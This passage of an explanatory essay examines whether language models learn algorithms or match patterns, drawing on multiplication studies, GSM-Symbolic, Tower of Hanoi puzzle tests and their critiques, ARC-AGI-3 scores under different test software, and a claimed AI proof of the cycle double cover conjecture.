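Pattern matching in this sense can include intermediate results. Fragments with the same hidden meaning, like the three descriptions of Carol, had similar vectors in a middle layer, and interventions confirmed that the model used them. The network looked up one result and then used it to look up another, much as a network can combine shuffles with a table of pairs. The definition limits what a network can infer from its data, but it allows an algorithm made of stored associations.

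When one token affected both steps, the models formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of that token. They failed to generalise fully under normal training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Training them to write out the intermediate result helped but did not remove the problem.

Real tasks offer other ways to generalise, which the random tables were designed to exclude. A network that has learned that the order of numbers doesn't matter when adding can apply this to numbers it has never seen together. A network can also reuse one operation at several steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds that the definition covers new combinations of data within one task, not new tasks.

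### Longer multiplications

Outside researchers cannot calculate a commercial language model's coverage because they don't have its training data. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) partly avoided this problem by training GPT-3 further on their own data, about 1.8 million multiplications that included most of the possible pairs of numbers up to a certain size. Without special training, GPT-4 solved only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers.

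After training, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new multiplications of familiar sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples contained every written step of long multiplication. Dziri and colleagues then kept training long after accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, spending $50,000 on plain answers and $40,000 on written steps, but saw no late switch to a general method like the one seen in modular addition. A fixed number of layers cannot explain the failure, because transformers can in principle represent multiplication.

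Models often got part of an answer right, usually the parts that required little calculation. In 412 × 379 = 156,148, the last digit depends only on 2 × 9. Rounding both numbers to 400 gives 160,000, which has the right first digit and the right length. The digits in the middle depend on many products and carries.

The written steps are better evidence than the final answers. In one test, GPT-3's training left out problems that multiply four-digit by two-digit numbers. When it answered such problems correctly, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one wrong step, so the steps were not a reliable account of how it reached the answer. Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had occurred more often in training than those behind wrong answers. They attribute this to pattern matching, although a network that had learned an algorithm might also be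 more reliable on the steps that occurred most often in its training.

They also proved that small, independent errors at each step make a correct final answer exponentially less likely as problems grow, but the same is true of an algorithm that occasionally makes mistakes. The sharp failure just beyond the training sizes is harder to explain by accumulated errors, because the number of steps increases only moderately there.

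### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In further versions, they added either two conditions that affect the answer or an irrelevant remark.

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The question also mentions, irrelevantly, that five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 25 models.

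| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in questions has a small and disputed effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues found a statistically significant change for most models, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that this score also varies by chance, because it comes from only 100 questions. A model that is right 80% of the time would typically score about 4 points above or below 80 on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

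Extra conditions make a question harder for any solver, so the drop in that column is weak evidence of pattern matching. The drop also nearly disappeared in o1-preview, one of the newest models in the study, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, and even o1-preview lost 19 points. Most models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same question, all without the remark. They probably failed because nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is a good rule of thumb. That rule would be a learned pattern for choosing which operations to carry out, but the models added, doubled and subtracted correctly in the kiwi question. The failure therefore doesn't show how they solved the original questions, since a model could choose its operations by a rule of thumb and still have a general method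 for carrying them out.

### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models, mostly of the newer kind that reasons at length before answering, on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

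Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at eight disks. In all four puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Reasoning models outperformed ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles but failed on large ones too. They also began to write less close to the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

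*The Illusion of Thinking* prompted several objections. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of its writing, argues that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for the 32,767 moves a 15-disk puzzle needs at several tokens per move. The comment also objects that the puzzles were not checked to make sure each had a solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs, this is impossible in a boat that holds only three people.

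In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main results remain, because the models also failed on much smaller puzzles, and neither output limits nor impossible puzzles can explain those failures. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

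Occasional slips in carrying out an algorithm could explain some of the mistakes. But if a model slips at a constant rate, its first mistake should come after about the same number of moves, whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12, which suggests that it did not apply one method consistently.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do worse at River Crossing than at the Tower of Hanoi because larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. The pattern-recognition view predicts this, but River Crossing also requires a search, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move. The comment makes the same general point, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

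Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether models could carry out the Tower of Hanoi algorithm themselves, so they did not allow tools. A model that can run code needs only to write a short program that prints every move.

### Games without instructions

The Tower of Hanoi is so well known that a model may have memorised its solution. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are hard to prepare for but that people can solve without special knowledge. In its first two sets, a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on tasks from the first set, and at least two ordinary volunteers solved each task in the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

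The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, a model receives

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 20 actions where this player took 10 scores 25%, so a low score can mean that a model was slow rather than that it failed.

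| 2026 | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first row gives the best result reported at the release. ARC Prize later revised the best result to 0.50%, from a different model. The figures for September come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves.

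Much of the variation in the table depends on what the test software lets a model remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to software that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold improvement, but the scores in the table differ by a factor of five, so they may not come from the same games.

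The comparison for Astra is clearer. The standard software let it keep notes of its choice. The Provider Adapter also preserved its earlier reasoning, and its score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% at the same reasoning setting. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the intermediate results the model could keep. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings of this kind if every customer can use them, but not software designed for the test. Such software can hide a lack of general ability. With a hand-made program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

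Testing a model on new games rules out a stored table of solutions, but not training on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and has not explained the model's improvement. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this if part of its success came from recognising types of game. The same may be true of Astra, which also appeared after the format was public.

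These scores are weak evidence of what a network can do in a single forward pass, because the models reason in writing over many actions. Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that a model can do far better with written reasoning than without it. A model that writes down rules and then applies them may be following an algorithm, even if each forward pass does little more than match patterns.

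### A claimed proof of an open conjecture

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger safeguard against memorised answers. One of them, the cycle double cover conjecture, concerns graphs, which are sets of points connected by edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that use each edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge belongs to two faces.

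In July 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved this conjecture and linked to a proof on its own website. Without independent confirmation, the company's statement does not establish the result. Checking a long proof takes time, and a single mistaken step can invalidate it.

If the proof is correct, the model cannot have recalled it from its training data, unless someone had already proved the conjecture without attracting notice. It may still have combined known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians often do. We cannot use Chang and colleagues' definition to decide whether this would count as pattern matching, because it covers only fixed-length inputs with single-token answers.
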